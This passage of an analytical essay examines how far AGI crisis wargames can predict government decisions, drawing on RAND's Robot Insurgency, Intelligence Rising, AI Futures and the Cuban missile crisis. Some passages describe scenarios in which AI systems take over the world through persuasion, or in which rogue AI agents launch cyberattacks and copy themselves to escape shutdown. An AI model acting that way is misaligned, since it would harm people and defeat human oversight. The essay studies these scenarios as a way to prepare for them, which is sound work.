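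In the AI Futures tabletop exercise, some players act as governments and one acts for the AI systems. Two of its sessions give a rough idea of what such a comparison could find. In one, the US government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had those qualities, the other players acted more or less as expected, and the AI systems won easily. China's weaker leverage may help explain the difference, so the effect of a belief seems to depend on who holds it. But with only one session of each kind, the difference could also have come from the players, from chance, or from the AI systems' goals, which the player in charge of them draws from a set of possibilities, some benign and some not.

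Comparing beliefs properly takes many more sessions than most designers run. War on the Rocks observes that wargames usually have few runs and uncontrolled variables because resources are limited. Two Moonshots had six runs, which would allow three for each belief. If belief made no difference and three of the six groups chose to strike, all three would still have been given the same belief one time in ten. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, or about six for each. Using them all for two versions of one scenario would have given 26 groups per version and a good chance of detecting a gap as wide as 30% versus 70%. But RAND would have had to give up the other eight scenarios, a serious loss for an organisation that wants to prepare officials for many kinds of crisis.

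A briefing can describe a fast takeoff, but it can't easily make players believe in one. Someone who thinks runaway improvement is a fantasy can read that it is four months away and play along without feeling the urgency of a person who believes it. Designers could instead group players by the views they already hold, but those who expect a fast takeoff may also differ in their politics or willingness to take risks. The best design would probably measure players' beliefs first and then randomly assign briefings within each group.

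Suppose such an experiment worked and found that 60% of groups strike when they expect a fast takeoff and 10% when they expect a slow one. This would be a solid comparison claim, the second of the three grades. To turn it into a forecast, an analyst would still need to know how likely a real cabinet is to expect a fast takeoff. If that likelihood could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the forecast chance of a strike would range from 20% to 50%, even if the players behaved exactly like the officials they represented. More runs would make the 60% and the 10% more precise, but only finding out what the officials believe would narrow the remaining range.

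## What changes when nothing real is at stake?

Players could share a cabinet's exact beliefs about takeoff and still decide differently, because their decisions have no consequences outside the room. Perla and McGrady make an enthusiastic case for wargaming in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), but they concede that "real people do not die in wargames." Players don't fear for their lives or answer for anyone's death. The countries they play keep no reputation afterwards, the players go home rested, and the events of the game end with the session. These four differences from a real crisis can bias results in opposing directions.

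### Fear and responsibility

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury had people choose between safer and riskier gambles. Multiplying imaginary prizes by twenty or more barely changed the choices, but when the experimenters paid the larger prizes in cash, people became much more cautious. An official deciding whether to attack a rival's data centres has far more to lose than anyone in a laboratory, so war game players probably take more risks than real officials would.

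However, the people in that experiment always had a safer option, and a cabinet facing a rival's runaway AI may not. In the worked strike example, a player should strike once *p*, the chance of a decisive advantage for the rival, passes 0.6. That threshold depends on the harm from striking relative to the loss from a rival's victory. If the lack of real stakes made the harm and the loss each feel a tenth as large, the threshold would stay at 0.6 and the game would be unbiased. But if a player feels only half the harm and all of the loss, the threshold drops to 0.3, and with *p* at 0.5 she orders an attack that she would have rejected in office. If she instead feels all of the harm and half the loss, the threshold rises to 1.2, and she never strikes because *p* cannot exceed 1.

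Games seem more likely to overstate a government's willingness to strike than to understate it. A real strike would have immediate consequences, such as retaliation and an inquiry into who ordered it, but players only read about them. A rival's decisive advantage is abstract even to a real cabinet, so a game weakens its influence on decisions less. But an official who had spent weeks afraid of the rival's system might be more willing to attack than any player.

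Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, collected answers from 82 of the 148 people who had played in nine crisis games. Very few said that the lack of real sanctions, such as a threat to their jobs, had spoiled the crisis atmosphere. Barringer and Whaley concluded that missing sanctions have little effect on how players decide but may well change what they decide, for example by increasing risk-taking. This is a conjecture, since they had no real crises to compare with the games. If it is right, an exercise could be good evidence of how officials would argue but poor evidence of what they would choose.

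### What immersion can replace

Defenders of war games reply that players forget they are playing. Perla and McGrady argue that a player has to act on the events of a game, which a reader of a novel can't do. They say players therefore suspend disbelief twice, once when they take on a role and again when they use it to move the story forward. Part of their support comes from an experiment in which students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, as if they had briefly doubted it. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much".

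Reports from people who watched games are more persuasive. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) found it "nothing short of astonishing" to see grown men abandon their families and commit themselves completely to a simulated role. Barringer and Whaley interviewed 25 players in person, and about three-quarters could still recall at least the purpose of the game and its crisis, in some cases after six years. But Bloomfield organised the MIT games, and his centre ran the survey of players. Barringer and Whaley also worried that players who remembered the games as an enjoyable social occasion would rate them too favourably.

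Strong emotion doesn't make a game accurate, as Dark Winter showed. In this June 2001 exercise, former officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States, and former senator Sam Nunn played the president. He later told Congress that the players had gone through "three weeks of simulated shock, stress, and horror" in two days. According to Perla and McGrady, the designers had set the disease's transmission rate far too high, which made the outbreak almost unstoppable. The players' distress was real, but it came partly from this error. An AGI scenario with an exaggerated takeoff could frighten its players just as much.

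Immersion may also wear off. Barringer and Whaley took fourteen situations from the MIT games and asked which American policy and outcome were most likely in each. People who had played the relevant game gave much the same answers as people who hadn't. The experience, however intense, had no clear effect on their expectations, although everyone answered on paper, with nothing at stake.

How much the lack of real stakes matters depends on the purpose of the game. Goldhamer and Speier's *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) lists both education and testing a strategy before real events do among the benefits of RAND's games. A player can learn a great deal from a crisis that feels only partly real. Testing a strategy is more demanding, because the result depends on players weighing losses as leaders would. Perla and McGrady claim only the educational benefit, and want designers to prepare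 leaders for the experience of deciding instead of trying to predict events.

### Reputation

When a government breaks its word, others are less likely to believe its next promise. A country's reputation in a game disappears when the game ends, so players should be readier than real leaders to bluff and cheat. Intelligence Rising fits this expectation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most games players secretly used underhanded tactics while publicly condemning others for them. In one of their examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI until safety research is complete, then secretly advances it. Real companies and governments also deceive each other, so frequent lying in a game does not prove that games exaggerate deception.

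Players' own reputations are still at stake in a game. One person Barringer and Whaley interviewed described "strong competitive and professional pressure to perform well" in front of peers. A player who hopes to get a job from another player may avoid a reckless move, or may order one to avoid looking weak. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising could look for this effect in their records by comparing broken promises in the five conference games, where the players were strangers, with those in the other 38 games. The comparison would be rough because the conference games were also much larger.

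Leaders also have to worry about their reputation with voters, and designers can recreate some of that pressure through the rules. In Intelligence Rising, the United States holds an election every two turns, which represent four years. The facilitator rolls dice for the result, taking account of conditions such as unemployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw US teams use actions purely to improve their party's chances, even though a team gets only two policy actions per turn. Players evidently respond to domestic politics when the rules attach consequences to it. In a game without such a rule, they will probably be too willing to make unpopular concessions, such as letting foreign inspectors into an American laboratory.

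### Fatigue

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, while a typical RAND exercise on AGI lasts two hours. Designers can cover a longer crisis by speeding up the clock. Bloomfield notes that an hour of play can represent a week or a month, with an umpire reporting what happened in between. The players then get a week's news without having gone a week on little sleep. Perla and McGrady point out that people can make decisions only in real time, however fast the game's clock runs.

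It is hard to say which way using rested players biases the results. A cabinet that has barely slept might mistake an ambiguous signal for an attack and lash out, in which case rested players would look too calm. But it might equally put off every decision it can, which would make them look too decisive.

Games create some stress, mostly through deadlines and competition between teams. After playing at MIT, one interviewee came to admire President Kennedy's reported emotional detachment through 38 divided council meetings on Cuba. That suggests the game gave him some sense of the strain, though far less than he would have felt in two weeks of a real crisis. Organisers could test the effect of fatigue by giving the same decision to some groups when they are rested and to others at the end of a long, sleepless exercise.

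### The last turn

The clearest effect in published results comes from the fact that nothing follows the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe races that end in hurried negotiations, after which one side often breaks the agreement and a cyber or military conflict follows "in the closing minutes". The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows why a known ending can have this effect.

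Suppose two governments have an agreement to slow down AI development, and each secretly chooses whether to keep it. If both keep it, they get 3 points each, and if both break it, they get 1 each. If only one breaks it, that government gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, breaking the agreement earns a government more points whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1 point each instead of 3.

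Repetition can rescue the agreement. Let *d* be the probability that each round is followed by another, and suppose each government threatens to retaliate permanently after the first violation. A government that always keeps the agreement can expect 3 / (1 − *d*) points in total. One that breaks it now gets 5 points, then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

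3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. When *d* is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 points and breaking it is worth 14. When *d* is 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 points and breaking it is worth 5.25.

If both sides know which round is the last, they break the agreement in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They can foresee this in the second-to-last round, so keeping the agreement then earns no reward either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start.

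Real people don't follow this reasoning quite so strictly. In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported an experiment in which people played 25 series of the prisoner's dilemma, each lasting ten rounds. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a series and then stopped. This resembles the pattern in Intelligence Rising, where players know the game will end that afternoon, regardless of what the scenario implies about the following decade.

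Intelligence Rising's victory conditions probably strengthen the effect by giving players a reason to use their advantages before the game ends. Bloomfield thought victory was "not a very meaningful concept" in political games or in politics.

The evidence from these games is less precise than the model. The facilitators completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't say how many agreements failed. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI. When one does, the facilitators can secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and tell it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one party cheats, but each party may still be unlikely to. If four parties decide independently, a 16% chance of cheating for each is enough for at least one to cheat in half of the games.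 Some agreements may also have failed because the players drafted them in a hurry.

### Could AGI be a real last round?

Governments might also cheat in the late stages of a real crisis. A government about to deploy a decisive AI system may believe that no one will be able to punish it afterwards. For that government *d* is close to zero, even though history continues. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China promises to let Western states build their own advanced systems if China builds one first, and ask what would stop it from breaking that promise once it had. They also saw trailing states start conflicts because they feared that a rival's power and values would become permanent, and real leaders could reason the same way.

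AGI could also break agreements by making cheating more profitable. If the reward for being the only one to cheat rises from 5 points to 20, *d* has to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89, for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating. A 70% chance of another round would be enough to sustain an agreement at the original reward, but not at the higher one.

People disagree about whether AGI would end the contest. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect a state even from a far stronger rival, the loser of the race could still retaliate and the contest would continue. A game in which players treat AGI as final may therefore accurately reflect their beliefs even though those beliefs are mistaken.

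In most games of this type, the session ends at about the same time AGI arrives, so if players break an agreement, it's hard to tell whether they did it because the game was ending or because AGI was close. Designers could separate the two by varying when AGI arrives and whether players know when the session will end.

| Version of the game | If players respond to the clock | If players respond to AGI |
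|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives on a known last turn | Agreements break at the end | Agreements break at the end |
| AGI arrives halfway, and play continues to a known end | They break near the end of the session | They break just before AGI arrives |
| AGI approaches visibly, but the end of the session is hidden | Few break | They break as AGI approaches |

The facilitator could hide when the game will end by rolling a die after each turn and stopping play on a one. An ordinary die makes *d* about 0.83, which is enough to sustain cooperation at the original stakes but not when cheating earns 20 points. A ten-sided die raises *d* to 0.9. Games would then last ten turns on average, which leaves twelve minutes per turn in a two-hour session, and some games would run far longer. A simpler option is to tell half of the groups that they will meet again next week and continue the scenario from where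 they left it.

### Which way the results lean

How an analyst should correct for all this depends on the move, so it isn't enough to assume that real governments would be, say, 20% more cautious than players. Players probably order strikes too readily because they won't have to live with the deaths, but they probably also offer concessions too readily because they won't have to defend them to voters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect something similar about the games in which players paused AI development before AGI. Pausing often prevented a catastrophe, but they call it "perhaps less realistic".

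When the lack of real stakes makes one choice easier and players choose the opposite, their choice is more informative about real behavior. Senior players' restraint in Cold War games is informative because using a nuclear weapon in a game kills nobody. In the invented Washington session, the players recommended offering mutual inspection and holding the cyberattack in reserve. The offer is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because the players didn't have to get it through Congress. Their decision to hold back the cyberattack is somewhat stronger evidence, because launching it would have had no real consequences.

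## How far do designers and facilitators shape the outcome?

The twelve players in the invented session held back their cyberattack, but someone else had already decided that the rival's system was four months from running away, that the story would leak after an hour, and that nobody would play the rival. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) divides a war game into ten elements, from its objectives and scenario to its analysis and audience, and treats each as a place where the game can go wrong. It defines a pathology as anything that stops a game from meeting its objectives, provided those objectives were realistic for a game.

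They consider winning support for a military doctrine a feasible objective in the right circumstances. Under this definition, a game that did so would count as healthy even if it provided no evidence that the doctrine works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say Intelligence Rising is meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game could raise awareness and still be a poor guide to what governments would do.

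### Scenario, options and briefing

Smith and colleagues wanted the Robot Insurgency scenario to cover both AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI, and chose to emphasise the loss of control. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and the government can't tell who launched it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack. Every group gets this news, whatever it recommended in the first turn.

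Their first finding is that the government needs to be able to attribute such an attack quickly. But the designers had withheld the culprit's identity, and their summary of the scenario lists the uncertainty over attribution among the decisions players face, so it is not surprising that the players wanted better attribution. The players did add that the best responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in locking down networks. This is useful, but it doesn't show that attribution would be the main problem in other AGI crises. If an AI company had admitted responsibility at the start, the players would have asked for different things.

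The players also received prepared courses of action, presented as their staffs' work. In the summary of the first turn, the government is already considering whether to shut down digital systems. Shutdowns then appear among the key issues, the missing capabilities and the plans that players wanted. Players might well have thought of shutdowns without help, since they are an obvious response to a rogue computer program. RAND could test this by not giving some groups the prepared courses of action.

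Between runs, the researchers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action to sharpen the discussion. This makes sense for a workshop that collects ideas, but it makes the groups harder to compare, and Smith and colleagues don't say what they changed. If the officials in the fourth run had disagreed with the analysts in the third, the cause could have been their experience or the new wording. All four groups agreed on working with China, which is slightly more impressive because the agreement held across the revisions, unless the revisions encouraged it.

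An expert briefs the players at the start of each turn and answers their questions. Some answers could settle a decision. If a player asks whether unplugging a data centre would stop the AI agents, "probably" would lead the group to one recommendation and "no, they have already copied themselves elsewhere" to another. The scenario can't cover every question, so the expert sometimes has to improvise facts about a system that doesn't exist.

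### Who runs the meeting

RAND's facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting and decides which half-finished suggestions the group takes up and when it has talked enough. Some of this steering is realistic, because a real adviser would do it too. But a real adviser might want to protect the president's favourite option or finish before the markets open, while the facilitator wants to draw out as many useful responses as possible.

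OpAnalytics recommends that someone other than the study director, who leads the research, facilitate the game, partly because the director may feel compelled to join the players' discussion and press a point. Intelligence Rising had no such separation, as the same three people helped design the game, ran all 43 sessions and wrote them up with a fourth author. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit to "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The three who ran the sessions also regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent.

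### The adjudicator as a player

Facilitators have the most direct influence when they decide what follows from a move. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013) argues that the usual methods become unreliable on new problems for which there is little experience or data, such as information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict. There is even less experience or data for an AGI crisis. Downes-Martin attributes the unreliability partly to the mistaken belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are really "dominant players".

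Small differences in a facilitator's judgment compound over a game. Suppose a treaty survives only if the facilitator rules in its favour when a legislature votes on it, when inspectors arrive and when a party tests its limits. The treaty will survive in about 51% of games if the facilitator gives it an 80% chance each time, but in only about 22% if the facilitator gives it a 60% chance. The players could behave identically in both sets of games, and an observer would probably find each ruling reasonable.

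Intelligence Rising lets players attempt almost any policy, so its facilitators had to make many such rulings on the spot. They sometimes differed in how they handled the same question, such as whether a government succeeds in nationalising a company or how safe an advanced AI system is. A player in an AI Futures game, which lasted more than six hours, complained that the game master had time only for quick, improvised decisions rather than accurate responses to people's creative strategies.

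Several of the patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report also match something in the game that favours them.

| Reported pattern | What in the game favours it |
|---|---|
| Companies advance faster than governments can regulate them | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States does | Facilitators made the US team pass extra checks, which stood for opposition in Congress or the courts |
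| Several teams reach the most advanced AI on the final turn | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough as an independent discovery that every team can use |
| Elections disrupt American strategy | The United States holds an election every two turns |

These patterns may still be true of the real world. Congress and the courts probably would resist nationalisation, but the evidence for that is what the designers already knew about American politics, and playing the game 43 times adds nothing to it. We can learn more from moves that the design did not encourage. For instance, the facilitators presented the Chinese government and Tencent as separate teams, so the two teams' habit of planning together came from the players.

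### Two AI Futures sessions

A role brief can influence a game even more than a ruling. Two AI Futures sessions ended in opposite ways. The humans won the first, which had a worried, competent US government, and the AI systems won the second, which had a worried, competent China.

The two briefs were asymmetric, because China also considered American dominance of AI unacceptable. China was in a weaker bargaining position too. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so China was happy to accept almost any pause that gave it a share of the future. It couldn't even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its counterproposal. In the second session, China had little to offer an American government that was winning the race and didn't fear losing control of AI. It also had little time, since the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence (AI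 far more capable than people).

The games also assumed that an AI could effectively take over the world by persuasion at an early stage, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. The participant who described both sessions wasn't sure real systems would be so persuasive. With less persuasive AI, the second session might have ended differently even if every human player had made the same choices.

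One participant's account of two sessions can support the claim that a capable government that wants to stop a race may fail if it has nothing to bargain with. It also suggests things to test, such as whether China does better when the scenario starts two years earlier. At least one other person involved thought China could have played more boldly, so its position may not have been hopeless. The sessions provide no evidence about how likely either government is to be cautious, because the caution came from the briefs.

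### From notes to findings

Designers also influence the findings by deciding what to record and report. RAND's notetakers listened for key issues, missing capabilities and "playbooks", or plans prepared in advance. They recorded needs that players stated and needs that the discussion only implied. After the game, RAND analysts reviewed the notes and chose the issues they thought had mattered most to the players' decisions. Smith and colleagues published seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks. Notetakers who listen for missing capabilities will find some, and a player who thought existing agencies could cope would have contributed little to any of the three lists.

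In the published lists, an item that came up once has the same prominence as one that came up every time. All four groups discussed backup systems for critical infrastructure, but only two raised public messaging, and players in only one pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications. But in the summary at the front, "many participants" indicated that the country would need secure communications and backup systems. Both statements can be true, since each group had at least eleven members, but an official who reads only the summary will probably think the worry about communications was more widespread than it was. According to Downes-Martin and colleagues, people rarely read a game's full report and prefer the briefing given straight after play, which Downes-Martin's group considered analytically invalid.

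A colleague who had not facilitated any of the Intelligence Rising games took charge of collecting the lessons from them. He gave the three facilitators digests of their own records, had each list answers separately, and then led a session in which they grouped the answers. This was a sensible way to stop one facilitator's memory from dominating the others'. But the facilitators had records for well under half of the games, and this method couldn't recover what nobody had written down. It also couldn't remove the influence of the facilitators' expectations on what they had noticed.

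### Sponsors and superiors

Game directors don't always control their own games. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) describes interference from three groups: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who commissions the game. He once watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative insist on changing a major game halfway through, despite the director's objections. The sponsor lost information it needed, and the analysts couldn't connect the results from before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer redesigned the exercise while leading a team in it. On a third occasion, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin the game's main objective, but the sponsor contradicted them when he insisted on a meeting.

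Some sponsors already have an answer and want a game that supports it. Downes-Martin notes that in nearly all cases of scientific fraud, the researchers thought they knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody in their field expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three conditions can exist around AGI exercises, since many of the people who run them have firm views on AI risk and no two groups play alike. Downes-Martin and colleagues stress that such conditions call for precautions but do not prove dishonesty. They recommend an independent review board with real power, and would let sponsors play the adversary but not their own side or the adjudicator.

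RAND initiated the Robot Insurgency exercise itself and paid for it from operating income and gifts, so the researchers faced no direct pressure from an outside client. RAND also states that donors have no influence over its findings. But the donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI, so funding may still affect which crises researchers choose to simulate. Smith et al. had two colleagues review the report, which is less independent than the outside board that the working group wanted.

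Clients paid for 22 of the Intelligence Rising sessions. Facilitators who hope for more bookings have a reason to make the games memorable, and an AI catastrophe is more memorable than successful diplomacy. There is no sign that this affected their rulings, but an outside reviewer would want to compare the paid games with the free ones.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over interference concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million war game that the US military's Joint Forces Command ran to test network-centric warfare, in which linked sensors and computers give forces a shared picture of the battle. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) reports that the game was set in Iran and that Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, called Red. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading*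 (2008) recounts that General William Kernan, the head of the command, had promised reporters "free play" in which Red could win.

Red won almost at once. Nate Jones of the *Washington Post* writes that Red attacked a US carrier group entering the Persian Gulf with missiles from commercial ships and with aircraft that kept radio silence. Nineteen ships, including the carrier, sank within ten minutes. The organisers paused the game, "refloated" the ships, limited Red's tactics and restarted it, and the US side won. Van Riper complained that the game had become a "scripted exercise", and *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) calls the game corrupted.

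A freer opponent can include generals and rulers who deceive each other, which a scripted enemy is unlikely to do. In the declassified memo *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), a man who played a Red commander says he hid details of his plans from the ambassador playing Red's supreme leader. He suspected that the ambassador was hiding his real intentions too, and concluded after the game that he had been right.

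The organisers had a reasonable defence for resetting the exercise. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a side destroyed on the first day could either sit idle for the next thirteen or be restored so that the experiment could continue. Naval Gazing (2018) argues that the exercise was mainly meant to test concepts, and secondarily to train people, so it made sense to learn from the surprise, reset and continue. It adds that the artificial conditions of such exercises can affect the result. In a real war, for instance, a carrier group can move freely to hide from its enemy.

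This defence justifies the restart, but not the claim that the later victory vindicated the new concepts, because the organisers had restrained the enemy that had defeated those concepts. The command later conceded in its own report that the limits on Red had scripted the ending. The first ten minutes were more informative. They showed that a cheap attack with missiles from unexpected places might overwhelm the fleet, a risk that needed investigating, but not that Iran would have sunk it.

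The designers of an AGI exercise can avoid having to restart it by deciding the outcome in advance. In Robot Insurgency, nothing that players recommend in the first turn can stop the AI agents from spreading. Intelligence Rising gives players more freedom, and games occasionally ended early because one team had gained a decisive advantage in cyber power.

### Would fixed rules be better?

One way to reduce facilitators' influence is to replace their judgment with rules. The Prussians' rigid rules were an early attempt at this, but Hanley (2017) notes in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that methods relying on the game director's judgment became more popular as gaming spread to other countries.

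Defenders of judgment reply that an open-ended crisis leaves no alternative, because designers can't write a rule for a move nobody has thought of, and finding such moves is often the reason to play. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* concludes that these games will still need human adjudicators, though designers should keep looking for tools to help the adjudicators. Gamers at the Naval War College, writing in War on the Rocks, accept that technology has many benefits but deny that more of it necessarily makes a game more rigorous.

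Rules can also hide judgment. In Intelligence Rising, the US team has to pass an extra check before it can nationalise a company. That check reflects somebody's guess about how strongly Congress would resist, and rolling dice can make the guess look objective. Downes-Martin and colleagues list black-box simulations, whose workings players can't inspect, among the ways to deceive a decision-maker.

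Still, written rules treat every group alike, and outsiders can criticise them before play begins. These advantages matter more for some claims than for others. An improvised ruling does little harm to a possibility claim, because the interesting part is that players thought of the move. A comparison claim needs consistent rulings, because otherwise the effect of changing facilitators could be mistaken for the effect of changing the scenario. A forecast also needs roughly accurate rulings, and nobody can check their accuracy for an AGI crisis.

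Downes-Martin gives a second reason why games on new problems produce unreliable results: designers treat the players' decisions as the main output. If adjudicators are players too, analysts should record their decisions just as carefully. In the invented session, the facilitator ruled that the rival would agree to talk but stall over access. A useful record would include the reasons for that ruling, the other replies the facilitator considered and how likely each seemed, so that someone who knows the rival better could disagree.

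## How do moves in a game differ from decisions by a state?

In the invented Washington session, the facilitator took one sentence to turn the group's recommendation into an offer that the rival had received and answered. Nobody played the president, who would have had to approve the offer, or the officials who would have had to write it, clear it with lawyers and deliver it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, Smith and colleagues also asked players only to advise the president, so the results are evidence of the advice a cabinet might give, but not of how the government would act on it.

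Suppose that 80% of groups in an exercise recommend offering inspections. To turn that into a forecast, an analyst needs three more numbers, which the exercise doesn't provide: how often the president follows such advice, how often he makes the offer when his advisers oppose it, and how often officials carry out his decision in a form the rival would recognise. If these are 70%, 30% and 75%, the chance of a real offer is (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) × 0.75, or about 47%. An offer that most groups recommend could therefore still be slightly unlikely. Many games that let players act don't measure the third number either, because an order succeeds once the facilitator accepts it, which sets that number at 100%.

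### Allison's three models

Most explanations of foreign policy treat a government as one person with a plan. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) calls this the rational policy model and describes two others. In the organisational process model, a government's actions are the output of large organisations, such as an air force or an intelligence agency, following procedures they set up earlier. In the bureaucratic politics model, those actions result from bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power.

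Allison illustrates the difference with chess. The pieces might belong to separate organisations that each move their own set by routine, or several players might share the board and bargain over every move. Somebody who saw only the moves would still assume that one player was trying to win.

An analyst using the rational policy model asks whether the inspection offer serves American interests, which is the question the twelve players spent their two hours on. An analyst using the organisational model asks whether any agency employs people who could inspect an AI laboratory. Allison's example is Russia in 1914, where the tsar could not choose partial mobilisation because the army had plans only for a full one. A player in a game could have ordered a partial mobilisation, and a facilitator who didn't know the army's plans would probably have allowed it.

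An analyst using the bureaucratic model looks at who would gain or lose from the offer. The State Department would run the talks, while the intelligence agencies might worry about revealing how they knew of the rival's system. RAND's exercises include some of this conflict, since players represent the interests of an office. But a player who gives way in the argument doesn't lose any of next year's budget or have to explain the concession to thousands of colleagues.

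Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor resolves the conceptual problems of the first edition. Allison's models are safer to use as a list of things to check than as a theory for forecasting decisions.

### Evidence that arrives late

The players in the invented session never saw the arguments behind their one-page intelligence assessment. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies already had several signs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Shipping analysts had noticed two Soviet ships with unusually large hatches riding high in the water, and inferred that they carried a bulky cargo. But the analysts knew the Soviet Union was short of ships, so they did not think this was significant. Refugees constantly reported missiles, and had done so since before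 the Soviet Union sent Cuba any weapons.

On 12 September a CIA agent saw the rear of a strategic missile. His report took nine days to reach headquarters. Two days before it arrived, the intelligence chiefs had met and concluded that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Allison considers their conclusion reasonable given the information they had.

Even a clear order took time to carry out. On 4 October a committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. In between, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly. Kennedy later doubted that he would have chosen as prudently with less time to decide.

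In an exercise, the facilitator hands players a sheet of paper with the kind of information that flight had to collect. This leaves out the delay, which could change the decision. If a real assessment spent two months moving through the agencies, the cabinet would learn of a four-month deadline when only two months remained. A rival's software would also be harder to observe than a missile site, so the agencies would have more to argue about.

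### Five days of changing minds

When the photographs reached Kennedy on 16 October, he gathered the advisers who became known as ExCom, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. ExCom is the nearest historical equivalent of the group that RAND's players represent. According to Allison, Kennedy and most of ExCom's members at first liked the idea of an air strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large one. Notes quoted in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* show that the Chiefs would rather have done nothing than strike only the medium-range missiles.

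By 19 October Kennedy preferred a naval blockade. According to History News Network, he met the Chiefs that day to tell them his decision, not to ask for their views. His advisers were still divided. In Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, former secretary of state Dean Acheson, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and CIA Director John McCone all argue for an air strike.

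Kennedy chaired another meeting the next afternoon. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* list at least nineteen attendees, and the meeting lasted two hours and forty minutes, longer than an entire RAND exercise. Afterwards General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told his colleagues that it was "not one of our better days". According to his account in the U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had cast the decisive votes for a blockade. The armed forces were also to keep an air strike ready. On Sunday morning, 21 October, Kennedy called in the Air Force's experts and asked again whether a precise strike could work.

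An exercise that covered only ExCom's first two hours would probably have suggested that the US government favoured bombing Cuba. Four days later, the same well-qualified group gave different advice. Such changes are the most serious problem with reading a short game as a forecast. RAND's players get a second turn, but it gives them new facts without extra time to reconsider the old ones. The principals who quickly chose a nuclear reply in the 2016 White House game may also have been giving a first preference.

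The records of the Cuban missile crisis don't agree on when the decision was made or who made it. The votes on 20 October were not decisive if Kennedy had already chosen on the 19th, and what he told the Chiefs was not final if he was still considering the air strike on the 21st. In a game, the facilitator writes down the group's choice at a clear moment, but a real crisis may have no such moment.

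ExCom closely resembled a short exercise in some ways. One participant recalled that its members were "fifteen individuals on our own", representing the president and not their departments. Another said that rank mattered little because secrecy kept their staffs away. On the first day, McNamara and his deputy outlined three courses of action in the 40 minutes before they returned to the White House. If an AGI crisis were equally secret, a dozen people around a table with a short list of options would be a fair model of how its first evening might go.

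But the departments had more influence than these recollections suggest. ExCom wanted a "surgical" strike that would remove the missiles and little else. The Air Force's plan also targeted airports, storage depots and the artillery opposite the American naval base at Guantanamo. That attack needed at least 500 sorties (individual flights) and looked like the start of an invasion. On 20 October Taylor had intended to tell Kennedy that there was every reasonable chance of hitting all the missiles. The next day the commander of the Air Force's tactical aircraft said he could guarantee no more than 90% effectiveness. Allison says this estimate was false.

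ExCom turned towards the blockade because members believed a surgical strike was impossible and had a moral objection to carrying out what they called a "Pearl Harbor in reverse". In an exercise, players can question the options their supposed staffs have prepared, but they can't discover that an agency has padded or misjudged an option unless a designer has planned for that.

### Lawyers, allies and Congress

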